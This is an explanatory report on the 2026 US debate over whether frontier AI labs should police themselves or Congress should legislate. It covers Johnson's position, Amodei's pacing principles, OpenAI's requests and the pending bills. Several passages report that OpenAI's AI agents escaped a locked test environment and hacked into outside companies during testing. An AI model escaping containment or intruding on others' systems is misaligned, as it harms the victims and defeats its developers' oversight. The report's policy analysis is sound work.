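# Should Congress let frontier AI labs take responsibility for safety before it writes rules? The position, its arguments and the objections

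## Who can set AI safety rules in the United States, and what Congress was asked to do in 2026

AI safety rules require companies to keep their artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some are laws, and many are promises companies make about their own conduct. By September 2026, the US Congress had passed no such rules for the most capable AI systems, and that month some of the companies that build them asked it to. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, answered that the companies should first take responsibility for the safety of their products, since Congress knows less about the technology than they do. Under this view, called the labs-first position here, the companies have primary responsibility for safety and Congress writes rules later, if at all.

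### Frontier labs and the harms at issue

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. A law needs a more precise definition. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover only developers that meet two tests. A developer must have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, a figure only the largest training runs reach, and must have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI concedes that computing power is an imperfect proxy for ability, because better algorithms may let models trained with less computing power catch up with today's best. It therefore wants the regulator to revise the computing threshold at fixed intervals.

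The debate is mostly about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The first two involve people misusing a model. Loss of control means that a model acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the size of these risks depends on what developers do. Whether someone can use a model for an attack depends on the developer's safeguards and testing. Whether the developer loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the developer is "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Most of the dispute in Washington is about whether developers should be required to hold models back.

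### Where a safety duty can come from

A federal statute is the most direct way to create a legal duty, but none on frontier safety existed in early September 2026. Congress had "refrained from imposing rules" while the technology advanced, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Congress can also pass a general statute and leave the details to an agency, which writes rules with the force of law and can update them without a new vote in Congress. No agency had a frontier safety statute to implement. The federal body closest to the subject, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models but does not regulate the companies that make them.

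California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) had enacted frontier safety statutes, which mainly require labs to publish safety information. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York law already require a safety framework, which explains how the company evaluates catastrophic risks, and system cards, which report the abilities and risks of particular models. ARI objects that the state laws require a lab to have a framework but don't guarantee that the framework is adequate.

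A federal law could also override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Preemption has caused problems for federal AI proposals before. In an earlier statement, Amodei recalled that the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a provision that would have blocked state action without offering a federal alternative.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It applies to private companies only through powers that agencies already hold, and the next president can cancel it. Donald Trump cancelled President Biden's 2023 order on AI oversight soon after returning to office. The order in force in September 2026, on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, dated from June. By ARI's account, the administration was also "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", which would put labs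 under government control without giving them a published standard to meet.

Courts act after harm has happened. Liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused, and the people harmed enforce it by suing. In September 2026 the labs could be sued, like any other company. The prospect of a large judgment may make a company careful, but it leaves the company to decide which tests to run before it releases a model.

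Labs can also set rules for themselves through voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges them to make or keep. When an industry sets and polices its own standards in this way, it is practising self-regulation. Most of the rules governing how labs handled severe risks in early September 2026 were voluntary commitments, and so is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which followed on September 29. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledged that frontier labs "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". Labs can change those rules when they like, unless a state law prevents it.

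So the labs were under a few binding rules, meaning duties that are based on a statute and carry a penalty for breach, and had made many more promises. Supervised self-regulation falls between the two. Industry or private bodies write or check the standards, and a government agency approves and enforces them. Many versions rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to check whether a lab meets safety standards. ARI judges that there is no healthy market in IVOs yet.

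### From the employees' letter to the request to Congress

Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a single week in early June when the White House issued its executive order, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were already circulating a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act.

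An accident made the matter urgent. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 28 employees of rival labs published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that senior executives were among the signers, and Fortune (2026) later put the total above 1,300.

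The letter is only a few sentences long. Its signers argue that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which means having AI systems build better AI systems. If the companies succeed, the models' abilities could grow faster than anyone can understand or control, and society may then need to buy time. But the signers say no company or country will slow down alone, because each faces competitive pressure from the others, and the technical and governance tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

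The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown or for safety rules. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks this restraint explains why so many people signed. People could sign whether they thought the danger was two years away or twenty. The signers included Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. xAI was the only conspicuous absence. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

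The letter's signers were a small minority of lab staff, though an unusual number were senior, and close to half worked for Anthropic. A count on the evening of publication, which Mowshowitz reproduces, found 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its AI lab DeepMind, or 9.8, 3.3 and 1.9 percent of staff based on LinkedIn numbers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could end in human extinction, complained that the letter still downplayed the risks. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either models that break out of test environments today or future systems that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought it had to be. The letter is good evidence that its signers agreed governments should prepare, but the ambiguity makes it rather weak evidence that they agreed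 on what to prepare for.

Pacing, the letter's central term, means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A week after the letter the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios and policy plans, tried to turn the idea into domestic rules. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers;
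- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave about 5 percent for making models more capable;
- a rule that companies may use only older models, perhaps nine months old, to help with AI research;
- a ceiling on risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors making the estimate.

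Under the second option, a company would have to publish the results and most of the code from its safety share, because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. A company that used that share to improve its products would bear the whole cost and give the benefit to its competitors. The group regards the fourth option as the best in principle and the hardest to run well, because it depends on competent assessors and a government that does not abuse the power. Its one substantive disagreement with the letter is that it believes the US government could require some form of pacing at once, with almost no preparation, though preparation would make pacing cheaper and more effective.

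By early September the warnings had grown sharper. On September 3 the lead sponsors of the three state laws called the recent incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

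OpenAI made its request to Congress on September 9, when Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", said that voluntary commitments were no longer enough, and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. The company also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had earlier declined to support. Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in the models' capabilities. Other motives are possible. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) observed that a well-resourced lab already does everything on OpenAI's list, so such a law would cost OpenAI little and its smaller competitors a good deal. Lehane anticipated this objection by proposing to limit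 the duties to the handful of labs at the frontier and exempt startups.

Three days later, on Saturday, September 12, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a slowdown (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown*, Slashdot, 2026, citing The New York Times). In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the employees had in July, arguing that the labs must slow the pace at which they improve their models, though without halting training. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step of the plan, which is to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company. Amodei asked governments to require the same of the other labs. The later steps are common limits among companies in democracies and then an agreement that includes authoritarian states. No lab could take these steps alone, and Amodei warned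 that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, both responded favorably, but the labs and their staff had asked for different things. The employees wanted the government to develop tools it might never use. OpenAI wanted a statute soon. Amodei wanted a slowdown, with government help where the companies could not manage it themselves.

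Congress was further from agreement than the labs were. Johnson faced calls to cancel the House recess so that members could legislate, but no bill had enough support to reach a vote. "There is no consensus," wrote Gold and Wu (2026) in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* on September 14. Bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee divided the labs. OpenAI was the most supportive participant, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would end by letting the industry police itself. Trump dismissed the push for limits on AI as a "conspiracy", and Johnson had "largely deferred to the White House", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Members of both parties told the AP that more guardrails were needed, but they did not sound as if they expected Congress to adopt any. After listing other things Congress had failed to do,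 Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" At the end of November, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described federal legislation as still largely stalled but said this could change once Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom and asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Johnson, by contrast, preferred a "partnership" with the companies. Both were responding to companies that had publicly said their own promises were not enough. The request left Congress to decide whether the labs or the legislature should act first.

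## The case for letting the labs take responsibility first

Johnson answered the labs on September 13, the morning after Amodei's essay appeared, and gave much the same answer a month later. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already told the labs to slow down on their own if they wanted to. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, wanted industry to draft the first rules, and Trump did not think AI needed new rules from Congress. All four would let the labs go first, but they disagree about what should happen after that.

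### What Johnson, Sacks, Tillis and Trump said

Sacks, an investor, was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Late on September 12, he replied to the labs on X that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so if they don't want superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) they need only "agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also told the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He told them to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability, the law that lets people sue over defective products. Two days later, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic," in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI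 developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

Sacks had been saying similar things all summer. In June he called AI "the new climate change", meaning a predicted catastrophe that people use to justify government intervention on very little evidence (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In August he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license drivers. Fortune (2026) answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

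On CNN on Sunday, September 13, Johnson said that the companies could halt their work at any time and that he always tells them, "You have a corporate responsibility to make sure your products are safe." Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, notes that this closely followed Sacks's post. In the same interview, quoted in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026), Johnson said "that's fine" if the labs wanted to slow down, but Congress had to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium". He sounded readier to legislate on NBC that morning, where he said "We have to put up some guardrails" and that he would call the House back for a vote "if we had a solution".

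Trump, who had been calling the alarm a "hoax", went further the next day, September 14. He posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes the posts and covers Johnson's press conference of September 15, where he called the industry's fears of human extinction overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said. He added that if the labs wanted to slow down, they should, and that they didn't need the government to tell them to.

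Tillis disagreed with the president that day about the hoax, but he also wanted industry to go first. He told reporters that the companies needed "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate themselves, and should then work out what would allow "a consequence if people fall outside of those regulations". Congress "could codify some of them", he said.

By the end of the month Johnson was relying more on existing law. On September 28 he told Fox Business that the labs have the same duty to make safe products as every other corporation, and that product liability law and "a labyrinth of federal regulations" already applied to them (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, *Speaker Johnson*, 2026). When CNBC asked him about AI guardrails the next morning, he said, "I hope it's voluntary" (Stan, *'I hope it's voluntary'*, 2026).

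He got his wish that afternoon, when the heads of the labs and other technology companies signed the voluntary Accord at the White House. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Johnson promised Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation. When a reporter asked Trump why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

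### The argument, step by step

Johnson made his case in pieces, over several interviews. Put in order, with some help from Sacks, it runs like this:

1. A company that makes a product owes the public a safe one.
2. The labs understand frontier AI better than Congress does.
3. The labs can slow down whenever they choose.
4. The labs disagree about what the guardrails should be, so Congress has no agreed standard to write into law.
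5. A law passed in haste would soon be obsolete, or would slow American labs enough to hand China the lead.
6. So the labs should act first, and Congress should write rules later, if at all.

The duty to make safe products is the least controversial step in the argument. The Accord includes it ("every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely"), and the labs that asked for binding rules have not disowned it. Putting the duty on the maker is also practical. If the size of the risk depends on the lab's choices, as Amodei argued, the lab can usually prevent a harm earlier and more cheaply than anyone else. Sacks's complaint about an approval process suggests another reason. A lab with government approval might use it as a defense in court, and might check its own work less carefully. But the duty does not by itself count against a law. Carmakers owe their customers safe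 cars and must also meet federal safety standards. Johnson therefore still needs reasons for Congress to wait before writing rules.

One reason Johnson gives is that the labs know more than Congress, which he told CNN is "obviously less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier". This is hard to dispute. A lab watches a model's behavior throughout training and can test it long before outsiders can use it, while members of Congress learn about it from hearings, briefings and the labs' own publications. A legislator who doesn't know which tests catch dangerous behavior may require the wrong ones, and the labs would then spend their safety budgets on passing them. But the labs have themselves asked for a law, which complicates the appeal to their expertise, and their knowing more doesn't settle whether Congress should defer to them.

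Johnson had fresh evidence that the labs are free to slow down. On September 28, the night before the White House meeting, OpenAI said it would not release its next planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not meet the company's safety standard, as Stan reported. No federal statute required that decision, and it presumably cost OpenAI money.

Scientists have also paused research together without a law requiring it. In July 1974 a group of prominent American biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, and in February 1975 they agreed on precautions for resuming the work at the Asilomar conference in California. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 that bound the laboratories it funded. Congress considered statutes but never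 passed one. This is about the best precedent for the labs-first position, although Berg's colleagues were mostly academics, with no shareholders or products to release.

Sacks thinks AI companies could do something similar without government help. His advice is slightly awkward because he calls for rivals to agree not to build a product while also warning against forming a cartel, and agreements between rivals to hold products back may raise antitrust concerns. A lab that slows down alone avoids the legal problem but still faces the competitive pressure that the employees' letter described.

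Johnson said on CNN that the labs "all have very different ideas on what the guardrails should be", and their separate requests that month supported his claim. If Congress had picked one lab's plan, it might have written that lab's commercial advantages into law. That is a real danger, given how few companies understand the subject. Still, legislatures often choose between companies' competing proposals, and an industry that could delay a law by disagreeing would have a reason to keep disagreeing. Johnson's account also changed on September 29, when he reported "great agreement in the room" and called the meeting a first step toward consensus (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). If he was right, the lack of consensus had become a weaker reason to wait.

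The last reason for Congress to hold back is that a hasty law would do harm. A bipartisan House task force that Johnson helped set up in February 2024 worked for almost a year and published its principles and proposals that December. A Senate group had published a 31-page statement in May. In the same remarks, Johnson said that much of this work had become obsolete by September 2026 "because the frontier labs are so far in front". A report is easy to replace, but a statute stays in force until Congress amends it, and Congress had found agreement on AI "elusive". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to a Democratic safety bill on September 29, saying that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".

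Johnson's House, however, could legislate on a new technology when it had the votes. Arjun Sethi, co-chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, praised the House for building rules for his industry, where one bill had become law and another had passed by 294 votes to 134. "Do the same for AI," he wrote, in a message for the third anniversary of Johnson's speakership that Johnson's own office circulated (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2026).

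The other worry about hasty rules is China, which Johnson raised more often than anything else. He said on CNN that a moratorium would mean "China will overlap us", and on NBC he called the loss of America's lead a national security threat. Sacks told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that once you fall behind in a technology race, "it's hard to catch up". Research breakthroughs can protect a leader, and so can an ecosystem. The platform with the most developers attracts the most applications, which bring in more developers and lock customers in. If AI works this way, a country that falls even a year behind might not catch up.

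Johnson argued mostly against a moratorium, which neither OpenAI nor Amodei had asked Congress for. Some members of Congress did want something closer to a ban. A bill from Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, would prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. The argument from China is strongest against proposals like Khanna's, and much weaker against a duty to test a model before release or to report an accident.

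### The precedent of 1997

"We need to handle this new technology like we have others in the past," Johnson said on September 13. The precedent that best supports him is the early commercial internet. On July 1, 1997, the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which set federal policy on buying and selling online. Its first two principles were that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce. The Framework favored industry self-regulation wherever appropriate and called for any necessary law to be predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple.

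The reasoning was close to Johnson's. The Framework argued that the internet was changing too fast for rules designed for telephones and broadcasting, and that clumsy regulation could stop a new industry from growing. American companies went on to dominate the commercial internet. Defenders of light regulation often give the policy much of the credit, though nobody knows how those companies would have done under stricter rules. The policy came from a Democratic White House, so deference to industry need not be a partisan idea.

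Even so, the Framework did not leave everything to companies. On privacy, the administration backed industry codes of conduct but said it would reconsider if they failed to protect people. Congress soon legislated in one area, passing the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in October 1998 to limit the data that websites may collect from children under 13. The Framework is therefore at least as good a precedent for Tillis, who wants some industry rules to become law, as for Johnson, who hopes they stay voluntary.

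The situation in 2026 differs from that in 1997 in two ways. Internet companies mostly welcomed the chance to lead, whereas OpenAI was asking Congress to regulate it. And the Framework dealt with matters such as taxes, contracts and privacy, where a mistaken policy could do serious damage but a later law could usually correct it. Some of the harms that worry the labs, such as a biological attack, would be much harder to correct.

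### Three versions of the position

People who agree that the labs should go first can still disagree about what the law should do. Johnson described the most hands-off version at his press conference on September 15, in which the labs police themselves under no new law. Each lab would then answer mainly to its customers and investors. As a reason to expect this to work, Johnson told CNBC that the executives "see the handwriting on the wall" and want to assure investors, consumers and the public that they will build AI safely. Trump's reason, that they are outstanding people, is a judgment about the executives at one lunch, and it doesn't cover companies that were not there or whoever runs these companies next.

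In defending self-policing, Johnson and Trump concede more than they seem to. Johnson accepts that AI needs some guardrails and promised a vote "if we had a solution", so his refusal to legislate is conditional. But he never explained what would count as a solution. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan already had a bipartisan bill, yet on September 29 Johnson promoted the Accord instead of describing legislation he would support. Since the Speaker largely controls what reaches the House floor, he could decide for himself whether anyone had met the condition. Trump, by pointing to his criminal and regulatory power over the companies, accepts that the government must be able to control them, but he thinks it already can.

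Tillis wants the industry to set standards first and Congress to codify them later. He expects some companies to break the industry's rules and thinks they should face consequences when they do. On September 29 he suggested "some sort of a certification" and compared it with the international standards for quality management, under which outside auditors certify that a company follows set procedures. The Accord also allows for later legislation, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". Tillis and OpenAI therefore disagree mainly about timing, and Tillis set no deadline for moving from promises to law.

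The third version relies on liability in place of rules. Sacks holds it most consistently, and Johnson drew on it when he told CNBC that product liability law "keeps everybody in check". It differs from pure self-policing because a judge or jury outside the company decides whether the lab was careful enough. Its supporters therefore concede that promises need the force of law behind them. The approach also works only if Congress leaves the labs open to lawsuits. When CNBC asked Johnson whether AI companies raise the possibility of exemptions, he said "it doesn't come up". It is harder to say how much lawsuits can do against rare and very large harms.

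Sacks made another concession in June, when he described Anthropic's Mythos model as being "at the level of a cyber weapon" and said, "if there's actually a problem, we should do something about it." He opposed a "knee-jerk" response. His position makes action depend on evidence of harm, which people who fear a sudden catastrophe would say might come too late.

A supporter could combine parts of all three versions, using lawsuits to back up the labs' promises until Congress turns the best of them into law. Johnson came close to this position in late September. Sacks would resist the last step. In August, on the *All-In* podcast, he attacked the idea of an industry standards body as a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that polices American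 stockbrokers under government supervision. Sacks warned that such standards would start out voluntary and become mandatory, at the expense of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Tillis hopes for much the same sequence. So a lab that takes Johnson's advice and helps write an industry standard doesn't know whether that standard will take the place of a law or become one.

### Who had moved by December 2026

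In an October interview with CBS, House Speaker Mike Johnson again called for "steady hands at the wheel" and warned that over-regulation or a moratorium would make the United States lose the race with China, according to the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson's *Speaker Johnson Sits for Wide-Ranging Interview in Louisiana with CBS' Robert Costa* (2026). Republicans then lost the House in the November elections. Johnson decided not to run for minority leader, and his party chose Jim Jordan of Ohio, as the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson announced.

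By the day of the Accord, some Senate Republicans, including Cruz and Josh Hawley of Missouri, already accepted that Congress should write some rules, which Johnson would say only if someone brought him a solution. Cruz objected to the Democrats' bill partly because he thought it would give the Commerce Department too much authority, but he said he shared the concerns behind the safety warnings. He was still working on a bill about catastrophic AI risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Hawley argued in The Washington Post that same day for mandatory testing before release.

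During the fall, Trump stopped treating the danger of AI as a hoax, at least on two occasions, but he did not accept that a strong law was the answer. Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026) reported that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026) reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

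In January 2027 Johnson stops being Speaker and Tillis, who did not seek another term, leaves the Senate. A Democratic Congress can then write a safety law without help from any of the four men, but Trump can still veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

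## The case for binding rules now

Sacks had told OpenAI and Anthropic to agree between themselves not to build what they feared. Both companies kept asking Congress for a law, and by the end of November each had described what it should contain. Several members of Congress had their own bills. Some advocates and academics wanted a law because they did not trust the labs, including those asking for one. All these groups would write very different laws, but they all doubt that promises are enough. A company can drop a promise that becomes expensive to keep, and the public may not find out until later.

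### What OpenAI asked for

In June the company published OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed building a national framework on the state laws and making CAISI the main federal body for frontier safety. In September Lehane summarized what the blueprint would put into federal law:

- common tests for frontier models, and assessments by independent outsiders;
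- stronger cybersecurity protections;
- clear rules for reporting incidents;
- greater national preparedness;
- shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successive generations of better AI on their own.

Lehane added two duties that respond to the summer's accidents. Labs would have to monitor their models for misaligned behavior and show that their safeguards work. If a model broke through another organization's security during development or testing and reached protected systems or data, the lab would have to notify the victim promptly in writing. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI was asking for a legal duty to report the kind of problem it had just been having.

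The list does not give anyone outside the lab the power to stop a release. The Next Web counted a mandatory alignment evaluation before deployment among OpenAI's requests, but Lehane described that check as something OpenAI already does before it uses a model widely inside the company. The June blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, found that CAISI could not block a model and that the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore be mainly a duty to disclose, and it would bind the labs only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

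Lehane says OpenAI would work with other labs on voluntary standards at once, "with or without government support", and would back state laws that Congress could later copy. The four California bills it endorsed would set up a process for approving independent assessors, regulate AI auditors, make gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards, and protect children who use companion chatbots. Johnson treats voluntary action as a reason to put off a law, but Lehane wants both and says industry standards should "complement—not replace" federal safeguards.

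### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic had also proposed a federal framework in June. According to The Decoder, the framework would have required labs to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. To stop labs from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators. The framework also included penalties for false statements, protection for whistleblowers and the authority to block risky models.

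By November 30, when Amodei published his second essay on pacing, he wanted the law to reach further into the labs' own research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, summarizes the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
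2. **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every company covered would have to admit the kind of evaluators that Anthropic agreed to in September.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
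5. **Pacing.** Once models reached set levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a new one without matching gains in safety and security.

The first principle matters because a model can do damage before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a law that applied only from release would have come too late. The second principle goes much further than OpenAI's list because it would let an outsider tell a lab to stop.

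Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the fourth principle, but Anthropic adopted one of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, took the difference as a sign of the pressure on labs to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals. During those 14 days, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work. Amodei called the arrangement an experiment and said the wait might get longer.

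A supporter of the labs-first position could point out that Anthropic did all this without a law. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company was moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens already moved, and it paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

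Still, the gap between 14 days and 60 is some of the best evidence for a law. Amodei runs Anthropic and could have chosen the longer wait. He evidently thinks the longer wait would be right if every lab had to observe it, but that Anthropic can't adopt it alone, at least for now.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, dismisses both numbers. In September he compared the labs to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. If he is right, a statute modeled on Amodei's principles could give the public a false sense of safety, and Congress should consider something closer to the bans described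 below.

Amodei also answered those who would rely on lawsuits by calling for regulation in addition to existing liability, with no legal protection for a company merely because it followed the rules. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

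### The bills in Congress

Some legislators had already reached the same conclusion as the labs. In September 2025, a year before OpenAI's request, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make the government test advanced AI. In September 2026 they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that their letter cited the recent incidents of AI agents breaking into outside systems.

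Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee worried that Congress would pass a weak bill or none at all. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, had co-sponsored the 2025 amendment that removed a proposed ban on state AI laws. Only Senator Thom Tillis voted against the amendment.

Four proposals say enough about coverage and enforcement to compare:

| Proposal | Whom it covers | What it requires | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
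|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Frontier developers with large revenues | Published safety frameworks and model reports, incident reports within 15 days, regular outside audits | CAISI, as a separate regulator, and the Commerce Department | A discussion draft from June. The sponsors moved its main frontier rules into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors) | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies | Transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours. Bigger companies also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and the biggest need continuing checks by an IVO | The Commerce Department, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day | Introduced in the House on July 23. Pending |
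| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Participation in a federal testing program before deployment | The Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025. Pending |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Developers of superintelligent AI or of systems with listed "precursor" traits | An end to such systems and a pause in advanced AI development | The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced in September 2026. Pending |

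The Great American AI Act is the broadest of these, with 45 sections on subjects ranging from catastrophic risk to teacher training. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal framework proposed so far, but also a compromise that "everyone hates". Obernolte, a California Republican who had long wanted Congress to override state AI laws, accepted real federal duties, while Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, accepted a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the ban was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed it.

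Bullock also found that the draft did not clearly require a company to improve its precautions if an auditor found them inadequate, although CAISI could penalize the company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records from one. The whistleblower protections had a similar gap, which matters because much of what worries people about frontier AI is legal. They covered employees who reported a violation of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law.

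Bullock argues for passing a repaired version in direct reply to Johnson's point that Congress knows too little. If AI becomes a grave matter of national security within ten years, and possibly within two, he argues, the government will probably have to intervene. Only the federal government has the resources and authority to do so, and it cannot build a competent regulator in a few months. It should therefore start now, before it knows exactly which rules it will need. In his view, if the government waits until it understands AI, it may never hire the people who could explain it. Bullock admits that the plan's weak point is that a regulator may not use its legal powers. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who would have been in charge, had generally signaled doubts about AI safety concerns.

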